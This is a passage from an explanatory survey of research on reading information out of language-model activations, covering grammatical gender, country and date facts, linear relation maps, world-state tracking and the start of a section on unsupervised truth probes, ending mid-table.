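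Even the successful transfers may not reflect a shared way of representing gender. For example, the word for "house" is neuter in all three languages (*hus*, *hus* and *huis*), and the alignment puts these words close together. A classifier trained on one language could therefore succeed in another by giving each word the same label as its translation.

Veeman and Basirat then tested ELMo, a recurrent network that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Accuracy in predicting the gender of Swedish nouns was 93.8 per cent at the input layer, 92.1 per cent at the next layer and 91.2 per cent at the last. They infer that the meaning added by the context acts as noise. However, the decline is small for a test set of about 1,000 nouns, and the input layer is computed from spelling, which helps in Swedish because certain endings usually go with one gender.

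The last experiment used new vectors trained on altered text. Accuracy was 91.4 per cent with the ordinary Swedish Wikipedia, 85.6 per cent with the articles deleted, and 84.7 per cent with words reduced to their stems. Articles therefore supply part of the information, but accuracy with both altered versions was still well above the roughly 70 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common gender. Some of the remaining information may have come from adjectives, which still agree with the noun when the article is gone. Some may have come from spelling, because fastText, the system used, builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word.

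### Taking agreement out of the text

Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, ran a stricter test, prompted by a claim from psychology. In 2003 Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported that German speakers tend to describe keys as *hard*, *heavy* and *jagged*, and Spanish speakers as *beautiful*, *elegant* and *fragile*, which suggested that a noun's gender affects how people think of the object. Two later attempts to replicate this failed. Kann reasoned that if the effect is real, it should be possible to predict a noun's gender from the choice of words around it, even with all grammatical endings removed.

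Kann trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia text in nine languages, using both the original text and a version in which software had reduced words to their dictionary forms. This reduction turns *la llave bonita* into *el llave bonito*. Word2vec treats every word as an indivisible symbol, so the classifier could not use spelling. The classifier was a neural network trained on frequent nouns of all kinds, but Kann tested it only on inanimate nouns that were not in its training data. Kann also dropped neuter nouns so that every language had two classes.

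With the original text, the classifier beat the majority-class baseline in every language, by up to 30 percentage points. With the reduced text, it rarely beat the baseline, and never by a significant margin.

Kann also tried a linear readout, which rotates the vectors so that one coordinate separates the genders as well as possible. The table gives the correlation between that coordinate and the true gender of held-out nouns.

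| Language | Original text | Only nouns reduced | Only other words reduced | All words reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Hebrew | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Italian | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Polish | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Romanian | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Slovak | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
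| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Reducing the nouns usually makes little difference, but reducing the words around them removes most of the correlation. In Polish, the single direction fails even on the original text. Kann reports that no correlation in the last two columns differs significantly from zero, but the Russian correlation of 0.42 is not small, and some gender information may remain there.

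Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, reached a similar result without a classifier. They measured the cosine between the two nouns' vectors in each of 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. In Italian, the average cosine was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. For the English translations of the same pairs, the gap was 0.009. They then changed the words around each Italian noun to their feminine forms and trained new vectors, which removed 92 per cent of the difference between the Italian and English gaps. In German, reducing the surrounding words to their dictionary forms removed all of the difference from English.

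The first attempts in Italian had failed because of a few very common words. The standard dictionary has separate entries for the masculine and feminine forms of some Italian articles, so reducing the text to dictionary forms left them distinct and removed only 12.5 per cent of the excess. The figure rose to 69 per cent after the researchers merged 29 groups of forms by hand, mostly articles, pronouns and blends such as *della* and *del* ("of the"). Evidently a handful of frequent words can account for much of the gender information in a noun's vector. This is a reason for caution about any experiment that removes agreement automatically, since it may miss some of these words.

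Nouns that share a gender in German also seem to be slightly closer in meaning. The English translations of same-gender pairs were closer than those of other pairs by 0.043, more than half the 0.076 gap in German.

When a readout finds the gender of a noun in a word vector, it mostly recovers traces of the articles and adjectives that agreed with the noun in the training text. The evidence doesn't show that these traces are all it recovers. In *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020) looked for a remaining signal in six languages by measuring how much the dictionary form of an adjective reveals about the gender of the inanimate noun it describes. The signal was statistically significant in all six, but tiny. In Spanish, where it was strongest, an adjective revealed an average of 0.066 bits about the noun's gender,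 out of a possible 1 bit in a two-gender language. Whether the noun was singular or plural revealed less than 0.001 bits.

These findings are compatible with Kann's. Williams and colleagues had 3.6 million uses of adjectives with inanimate nouns in Spanish alone, enough to detect a trace far too weak for a reliable readout. They do not establish what causes this trace. Stereotypes about objects could produce it, but so could the overlap between gender and meaning, since similar things tend to be described with similar adjectives.

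The same ambiguity affects a study of large language models. In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) had a model supply adjectives for nouns in ten languages, then translated the adjectives into English, which removes gender agreement. A classifier predicted a noun's gender from the translated adjectives better than chance, even in a language left out of its training.

### Separating grammar from meaning

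Agreement makes stereotypes hard to measure in a language with noun classes. Gonen and colleagues give an example from Italian word vectors. On the direction from *lei* ("she") to *lui* ("he"), *secolo* ("century") scores 0.073 and *zuppa* ("soup") scores −0.079. In English vectors, *nurse* scores −0.10 on the corresponding direction. *Zuppa* therefore scores almost as feminine as *nurse* does, but only because it is a grammatically feminine noun.

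Grammatical gender can affect word embeddings more than gender stereotypes do. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) used an association test like that of Kresin and colleagues. In Spanish, masculine and feminine nouns differed by 2.38 on this test, while career words and family words differed by 0.13. After they reduced the words in the text to their dictionary forms, the difference between masculine and feminine nouns fell below 0.2 in every language.

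Where retraining is impractical, one can try to separate the two kinds of gender in the finished vectors. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated two directions for Spanish and French. The semantic direction, *s*, came from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man"), by the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for English. The grammatical direction, *g*, came from a linear discriminant fitted to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, which classified held-out nouns with an accuracy of 92 per cent in Spanish and 83 per cent in French. The two directions had a cosine of 0.389. To separate them, the researchers subtracted the overlap:

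s′ = s − (s·g)g

A cosine of 0.389 corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees. Two readouts of the same concept can be just as far apart, as in the two-number example, so the angle alone does not establish that the directions stand for different things. Better evidence comes from how words score on the corrected direction. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most inanimate nouns, such as those for "map" and "spoon", lay near zero on *s′*, while masculine and feminine occupation words fell on opposite sides. The feminine occupation words lay further from zero than the masculine ones. This asymmetry did not appear on the grammatical direction, and Zhou and colleagues interpret it as bias.

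Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, applied this approach to transformers. They used almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French and read the final layer of four BERT-type models. They estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways and removed it from the activations. They then scored how much this reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, and separately how much of the gap between pairs such as *profesor* and *profesora* remained.

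| Direction removed | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.44 | 0.87 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the difference of means captures grammatical gender best, but their noun score favours it almost by definition. Removing the direction μ_F − μ_M from every activation closes the gap between the two class averages along every direction. The gap should nearly disappear on new nouns of the same kind too, and with plain averages the scores were between 0.95 and 0.99. Versions that gave some nouns less weight lowered the overall figure to 0.93. The table is useful for choosing which direction to remove, but it is weak evidence of which one classifies nouns best.

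The directions also lack the control that Kann applied to word vectors. Xiao and Li generally got the best balance of the two scores from short, neutral template sentences, but they adjusted the articles in these templates to agree with the noun. A model that reads *la* next to *llave* can copy the gender from the article, so the activation at the noun may reflect the article rather than anything the model has learned about the noun. Sentences with no words that agree with the noun would be a fairer test.

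### Gender shared between languages

A model trained on many languages could represent gender separately for each language or reuse the same parts. Stańczak studied two multilingual transformers, m-BERT and XLM-R, across 43 languages, and looked for the individual numbers in the activations that were most informative about categories such as gender. Languages partly shared these numbers, with more overlap between close relatives and between languages with plenty of training text. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found that linear classifiers also transfer between languages. In m-BERT, a classifier trained on French was right on 98.1 per cent of English examples, against 99.3 per cent for one trained on English. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so this result presumably concerns the gender of people.

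Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended this work to Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They fitted a logistic regression for each language and grammatical category to activations from the middle layer, summed over all the tokens of a sentence. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and identified the 32 that most affected each probe's output. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Across all categories, removing every feature that at least two languages shared cut the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

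A shared feature of this kind would respond to feminine words in both Spanish and German, even when a noun and its translation differ in gender, as *llave* (feminine) and *Schlüssel* (masculine) do. Because the probes used activations summed over a whole sentence, they could also pick up gender from articles, adjectives and pronouns, so the result does not establish whether the model represents a noun's gender at the noun itself.

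Common ancestry between languages may matter less than the results of Stańczak and of Veeman and Basirat suggest. Xiao and Li cite a 2025 study by Schröter and Basirat which found that gender information transferred best between languages with the same set of genders, and that common ancestry was less important.

Even within a single language, a model may handle gender less uniformly than a single direction implies. The German article *der* marks masculine nouns in the nominative, but also feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used this overlap to test whether models choose articles by an abstract rule. For pairs of gender and case combinations, they trained a change to the model's weights to swap one article for the other and leave all other combinations alone. These changes frequently altered the articles in other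 combinations anyway. In the BERT-type models, the method often treated a swap of *der* and *die* the same way whether the two articles differed in gender or only in case. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. A direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in the nominative could therefore partly reflect the words *der* and *die*. Testing the same readout on dative sentences, where feminine nouns take *der*, would help show whether it tracks the noun's gender or the article.

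## Facts about countries, people and objects

Most facts have many more possible values than gender, which has only two or three. A country can lie at any latitude, and a musician can play any of dozens of instruments. Researchers have still read such facts with much the same tools, first from word vectors and later from transformer activations.

### Database entries from word vectors

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to recover the contents of FreeBase, a public database, from word vectors. They used existing word2vec vectors of 1,000 numbers each, trained on 100 billion words of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. For the countries, FreeBase had 707 numeric facts, such as the fertility rate in 1994, and 247 yes-or-no facts, such as membership of the World Bank.

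The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each fact. For numeric facts, they rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and treated the regression's probability as the predicted value. They trained on 60 per cent of the countries, used 20 per cent to choose settings and tested on the rest.

Predictions of numeric facts are scored by rank error. For example, a country's predicted population gives it a place in the ranking of all countries by population, and the error is the distance between that place and its true one, divided by the number of countries.

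| | Yes-or-no facts, countries | Yes-or-no facts, cities | Rank error, countries | Rank error, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Word vectors | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The baseline always gives the most common answer or the average value. The upper bound comes from the same regression with the FreeBase entries themselves as input, so it only has to learn to copy them. The increase from 0.86 to 0.90 looks small because most of the yes-or-no facts are true of few countries, so "no" is usually right. The F-score rises from 0.13 to 0.51, with an upper bound of 0.77.

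Some apparently arbitrary facts could be read from the word vectors. Telephone calling codes had a rank error of 0.12, against 0.27 for the baseline, because the codes follow geography. Codes starting with 2 belong to Africa, those with 3 mostly to southern and eastern Europe, and those with 4 to western and northern Europe. The word vectors did worse than the baseline (0.26 against 0.23) on the numeric country codes of the standards body ISO, which run in roughly alphabetical order. The readout for calling codes therefore probably uses a country's location, which news stories often reveal, and works without the vectors containing the codes themselves.

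The accuracy of readouts for economic facts also depends on what people write. The rank error was 0.11 for output per person but 0.22 for total output, presumably because journalists describe Luxembourg as rich far more often than they mention that its economy is small.

Location was the easiest numeric fact to read, with a rank error of 0.07. Distances between cities, calculated from the predicted coordinates, correlated with the true distances at 0.88. The cosines between the original vectors correlated with distance much less strongly, at 0.45 in absolute value. The readout mistakenly placed Nauru, a Pacific island, in the Indian Ocean, where better-known islands such as the Seychelles lie.

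### Coordinates and dates in a transformer

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, carried out a much larger version of this experiment on Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran six collections of names and headlines through the models and stored the activation at the last token of each one. Then they fitted ridge regressions, which choose the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

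The second term keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. Predicting a place's location takes two readouts, one for latitude and one for longitude. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Collection | Entries | Fact | Linear, 7 billion parameters | Linear, 70 billion | Nonlinear, 70 billion |
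|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

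The last column shows the results of using a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network does almost no better, so the weighted sum misses little of what such a network could find. The years may still lie on a curve inside the model, since a weighted sum can also read a position on a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves to the same release dates.

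Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompting for the latitude and longitude made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever it processes the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used a simpler method, averaged word vectors, and reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same world places.

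A probe could score well here even if the model had no representation of latitude. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The regression could then give the direction for France a weight of about 46, the direction for Norway a weight of about 61, and so on. The probe would place everything at the centre of its country, and the resulting map would look quite good, but the probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels, not from the activations.

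To test whether the probe relied only on country membership, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting it. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put an omitted country in the right direction from the middle of the map, but at the wrong distance. This is evidence against country membership as the whole explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the model could still have directions for larger regions. The worry is smaller for historical figures, because leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

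They also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. The researchers gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" and fixed this neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They compared it with nine other neurons from the same layer. The experiment used only three prompts, but it connects the dates a probe can read to the dates the model writes.

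### A readout from the model's own derivatives

Many facts link a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the relation "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. An ordinary probe for instruments would need labelled musicians and a separate output for every instrument. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) instead obtained a readout for such relations from the model's own computation.

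Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the activation at the last token of the name in one of the earlier layers, and let *o* be the activation in the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. Everything that happens in between is some complicated function *F* that turns *s* into *o*. Close to a particular subject s₀, a smooth function is almost straight:

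F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry records how fast one number in *o* changes when one number in *s* increases slightly. Multiplying out the bracket gives a linear map,

o = Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀

This map describes the model near one musician. To get a map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues computed *W* and *b* for eight examples and averaged them. If the average works on new names, the model's function from musician to instrument must be close to linear, because if it curved a lot between musicians, the eight maps would differ and their average would fail.

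The averaged slopes were consistently too shallow. For a move from one country to another, the true change in the output was about 4.2 times what *W* predicted for capitals, and for athletes and their sports it was about 2.5 times. The researchers blame layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the model. Their remedy is to multiply *W* by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

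o ≈ βWs + b

The model's own output step then turns this estimate of *o* into a word.

GPT-J has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so *W* has almost 17 million entries. Each example here supplies a full Jacobian with 17 million derivatives, whereas a labelled example for a probe supplies only one input and one output. A probe could not reliably learn that many weights from eight labelled examples. The researchers also tried fitting an ordinary linear regression to the same number of examples, and adding to *s* a constant vector, the transformer's counterpart of the offset from *man* to *king*. Both reproduced the model's answers less well than the Jacobian method did.

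The method differs from a probe in two other ways. Its derivatives describe how the model's own output responds to the subject, whereas a probe may learn to rely on something that is only correlated with the label, as the readout for calling codes did. The map can also produce any word in the vocabulary, while a probe chooses from a fixed set of classes. The method still needs some tuning, since the researchers searched for the best layer separately for each relation.

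### Which relations have a linear map

The tests covered 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. Most of the relations were factual, such as where a company has its headquarters, and the rest concerned common sense, grammar and stereotypes. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that the model completed correctly and measured two things.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model produce the same first token. Causality is the success rate of an edit. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, take the output activation o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and work backwards to the necessary change in the subject:

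Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers added Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue. The edit succeeded if "guitar" became the top prediction. They replaced the exact inverse with one that keeps only the strongest directions of *W*, because the exact inverse magnifies noise in the weak ones.

| Relation in GPT-J | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
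| Gender stereotype of an occupation | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Gender of a first name | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
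| Head of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

In 48 per cent of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. Averaged over all relations, faithfulness was 0.59 and causality 0.81. The map worked especially well for grammatical relations, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that it is highly effective for word forms even without the constant *b*.

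Linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one layer. The number of possible answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear map works for past tenses, which have 76, but scores only 0.15 for the evolved forms of Pokémon, which have 44. A model has to memorise each evolved form separately, whereas most past tenses follow a rule.

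Edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions in almost every relation. For the heads of companies, 31 per cent of edits worked, but the map reproduced only 6 per cent of the model's answers. Moving an activation in a useful direction is evidently easier than predicting the result of the model's computation. The edits are good evidence that these directions affect the output, but faithfulness, meaning how often the map reproduces the model's answers, is the stricter test of whether the computation is linear.

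Hernandez and colleagues also applied the maps to prompts designed to mislead the model. One type stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked for the capital. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood and answered 2 per cent of such prompts correctly. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first for 54 per cent of them and in the top three for 71 per cent.

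Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned the maps into concept directions. Running the map backwards from "France" gives a direction in the subject's activation that represents "located in France". The method assigns a city to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's activation.

| Method, in Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | Causality |
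|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average activation of each class | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The inverted map also did better on both measures in GPT-J. The original method mapped to the model's last layer and considered only the first token of the answer. Chanin and colleagues used an earlier layer and averaged over all the answer's tokens, and these two changes account for part of the improvement. The test left out relations such as capitals, where every subject has its own answer, because there would be no unseen example of the same class to test on.

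### What the maps pick up

A map fitted to "capital of a country" may contain nothing specific to capitals. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender stereotypes of occupations, university degrees and character traits were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map scored higher on character traits than the map fitted to them. Relations whose answer is a country formed a similar group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject.

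Some of the overlap was unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because *brightest* begins with *bright* and the score counts only the first token.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, separated each map into a matrix and a constant in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness followed the same overall pattern as in GPT-J, at 87.5 per cent for capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers. The researchers then chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named both cities correctly for all 22, but the map for capitals gave the right capital for only 12. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its matrix, the part that depends on the subject, with the matrix from the map for largest cities. The constant alone gave none. In this small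 sample, then, the constant determined which question the map answered, and the matrix supplied general information about the country that could be used for either question.

This suggests that whether a relation has a good linear map may depend largely on the subject's activation. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues built a readout that has no access to the relation and uses derivatives from the neutral prompt "… is known for" to rank the words the model is ready to produce about a subject. Across 28 relations, its rank for the model's answer predicted how faithful the relation's map was, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For three of those six, a simpler readout that feeds the subject's activation straight into the output step predicted faithfulness better.

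A linear map is more likely to exist when the model readily connects the answer with the subject. When OLMo wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned a city's country in 96 per cent of cases but a person's father in 11 per cent. Earlier work that Rohweder and colleagues cite attributes part of the variation to how often the subject and object occur together in the training text.

The gender of first names stood out most among the relations that did better than this account predicts. Its map was 29 percentage points more faithful than predicted, even though no name is "known for" its gender. Because there are only two possible answers, a map can be right even when the answer isn't prominent in the subject's activation. A score of 0.80 for the gender of names is therefore much less impressive than the same score for capitals.

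The usual scoring also overstates the map's accuracy on some relations. OLMo's answers about where people studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the map counted as correct if it produced that word alone. Ambiguous names can make the scoring understate accuracy. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral readout ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" near the top, apparently because the model had confused him with the rabbi Henry Sobel. In such a case, the map may fail because the model confused two people rather than because the fact is encoded nonlinearly.

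The amount of data also matters. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps with many more examples per relation to predict the answer's output embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to score that word as the next token. Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding of this kind. With the additional data, the mean reciprocal rank reached 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for companies. This measure is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. Random guessing would put the right answer first about once in 100,000 tries.

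The two results can both be right. A map fitted to many labelled facts can find information in the subject's activation even if the model retrieves that information nonlinearly, but the maps from derivatives work only if the retrieval is nearly linear. The failures on company heads and parents are therefore better evidence about how the model answers than about what its activations contain.

It is also unclear how stable the maps are. Hernandez and colleagues reworded the prompts for four relations and found that it made little difference. For capitals, faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. But according to Rohweder and colleagues, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

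### Facts that hold only in one text

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether activations record facts that a model can't learn during training, such as the contents of a beaker in a story it has never read. In their first task, Alchemy, each text lists seven beakers and their contents, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. The text never states what the beakers contain afterwards.

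The researchers used BART and T5, two transformers that consist of an encoder, which turns the text into activations, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. They trained both further to predict the next instruction, then left the models unchanged and fitted a probe to the encoder. For each possible outcome, such as "the first beaker has 3 red", they ran that sentence through the same encoder and averaged its activations into a vector *p*. They also averaged the activations over the beaker's description at the start of the text, giving *x*. The probe learns a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* and chooses the outcome with the highest score

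p · (Wx + b)

The probe reads the final contents from the activations at the words that describe the initial contents. The activation at "2 green" can reflect a later instruction because the encoder, unlike a left-to-right model, processes text in both directions.

The second task, TextWorld, is a text adventure in which a player opens doors and moves objects. The probe had to label statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown. In the table, an object counts as correct only if the probe labels every statement about it correctly, and a whole state counts as correct only if every object in it does.

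| | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single objects or pairs | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
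| Always choosing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

On single beakers, the probe beat a random network by only about 10 points, because most beakers keep their contents, which appear explicitly in the text. The beakers whose contents changed are more informative, because assuming that nothing changed is always wrong for them. The probe on BART was right on 55 per cent of these and 87 per cent of the unchanged ones. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent after one action to 67 per cent after four.

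Whole-state accuracy is a strict measure. A probe that gets each of seven beakers right 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get all seven right only about 13 per cent of the time. But the activations also contain more information than the linear probe recovered. Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations, and it got 53.5 per cent of whole states right, against 7.6 per cent for the linear probe. The same decoder got none right from a random network's activations, so it was not simply working out the states from the text.

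The location of the information differed between the tasks. In Alchemy, a probe that read one beaker's state from the description of another did barely better than always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from a different object's name lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points.

To test whether the model uses these activations, the researchers wrote two texts with the same seven beakers. One ends by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. If the activations record each beaker's state, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty, and the decoder should stop generating instructions to pour from either.

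With the mixed activations, 75.4 per cent of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two originals. For BART, the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent. The decoder clearly uses the activations at these positions. But the swap replaced every number in the activations, not just the part that the probe reads, so it does not show whether the decoder uses the probe's directions.

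More recent work studies models that read from left to right. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) decodes the state after every sentence of bAbI, a collection of short test stories. It distinguishes between what can be decoded from a single activation and what a decoder works out by combining information over several sentences. This matters because a decoder that receives a whole series of activations could track the state itself.

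*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B on texts that place objects in boxes, move them around and then ask about one box. If the model updates a complete record as it reads, a linear probe at the final token should recover the location of every object, but the probe did poorly on objects that the text had mentioned. The paper concludes that the model does not keep such a record there, and instead gathers the facts about a box once the question identifies it. A probe may therefore find no trace of a fact at the final token even when the model can answer a question about it. This is compatible with the findings on BART and T5, because their encoders process the whole text at once and the probes were applied to each beaker's own description.

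## Telling true statements from false ones

A single word such as *queen* has a gender, but the truth of a statement depends on how its words are combined. A readout that adds up a fixed score for each word can't capture this. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. The true pair contains the same words as the false pair, so the two pairs have the same total score, and the readout can't score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it. When a weighted sum of a transformer's activations sorts all four correctly, the model must already have combined the city with the country.

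A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth, because true statements also tend to be more probable as text, more widely believed and easier to find in a textbook. Most of the research since 2022 has been an attempt to distinguish truth from these other properties.

### Finding a direction without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without training the readout on true/false labels. They worried that human labelers make mistakes and that some questions are too hard for people to judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

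It starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The model processes both texts, which gives two activations, x⁺ and x⁻, at the last token. One text is right and the other is wrong, but the most obvious difference between them is the answer word itself. To remove that difference, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the average of all the "No" activations from each x⁻:

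x⁺ − μ⁺ and x⁻ − μ⁻

A linear readout then converts each result to a probability, p⁺ or p⁻, that the text is right. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when the smaller probability is zero. A few values show that neither term is enough alone.

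| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The readout could satisfy the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and the confidence term alone by answering 0 to everything. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that extreme probabilities lower the loss however uncertain the model may be, so p⁺ doesn't indicate the model's confidence. The last two rows illustrate this side effect.

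For a new question, the readout averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. But a readout with every answer reversed has the same loss, so training doesn't determine which side means yes. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and kept the more accurate one, so accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent.

They tested the method on ten datasets covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news stories, the endings of short stories, common sense, and factual questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers the question directly, adjusted so that the model gives each answer half the time. Logistic regression trained on the true labels served as a ceiling.

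| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
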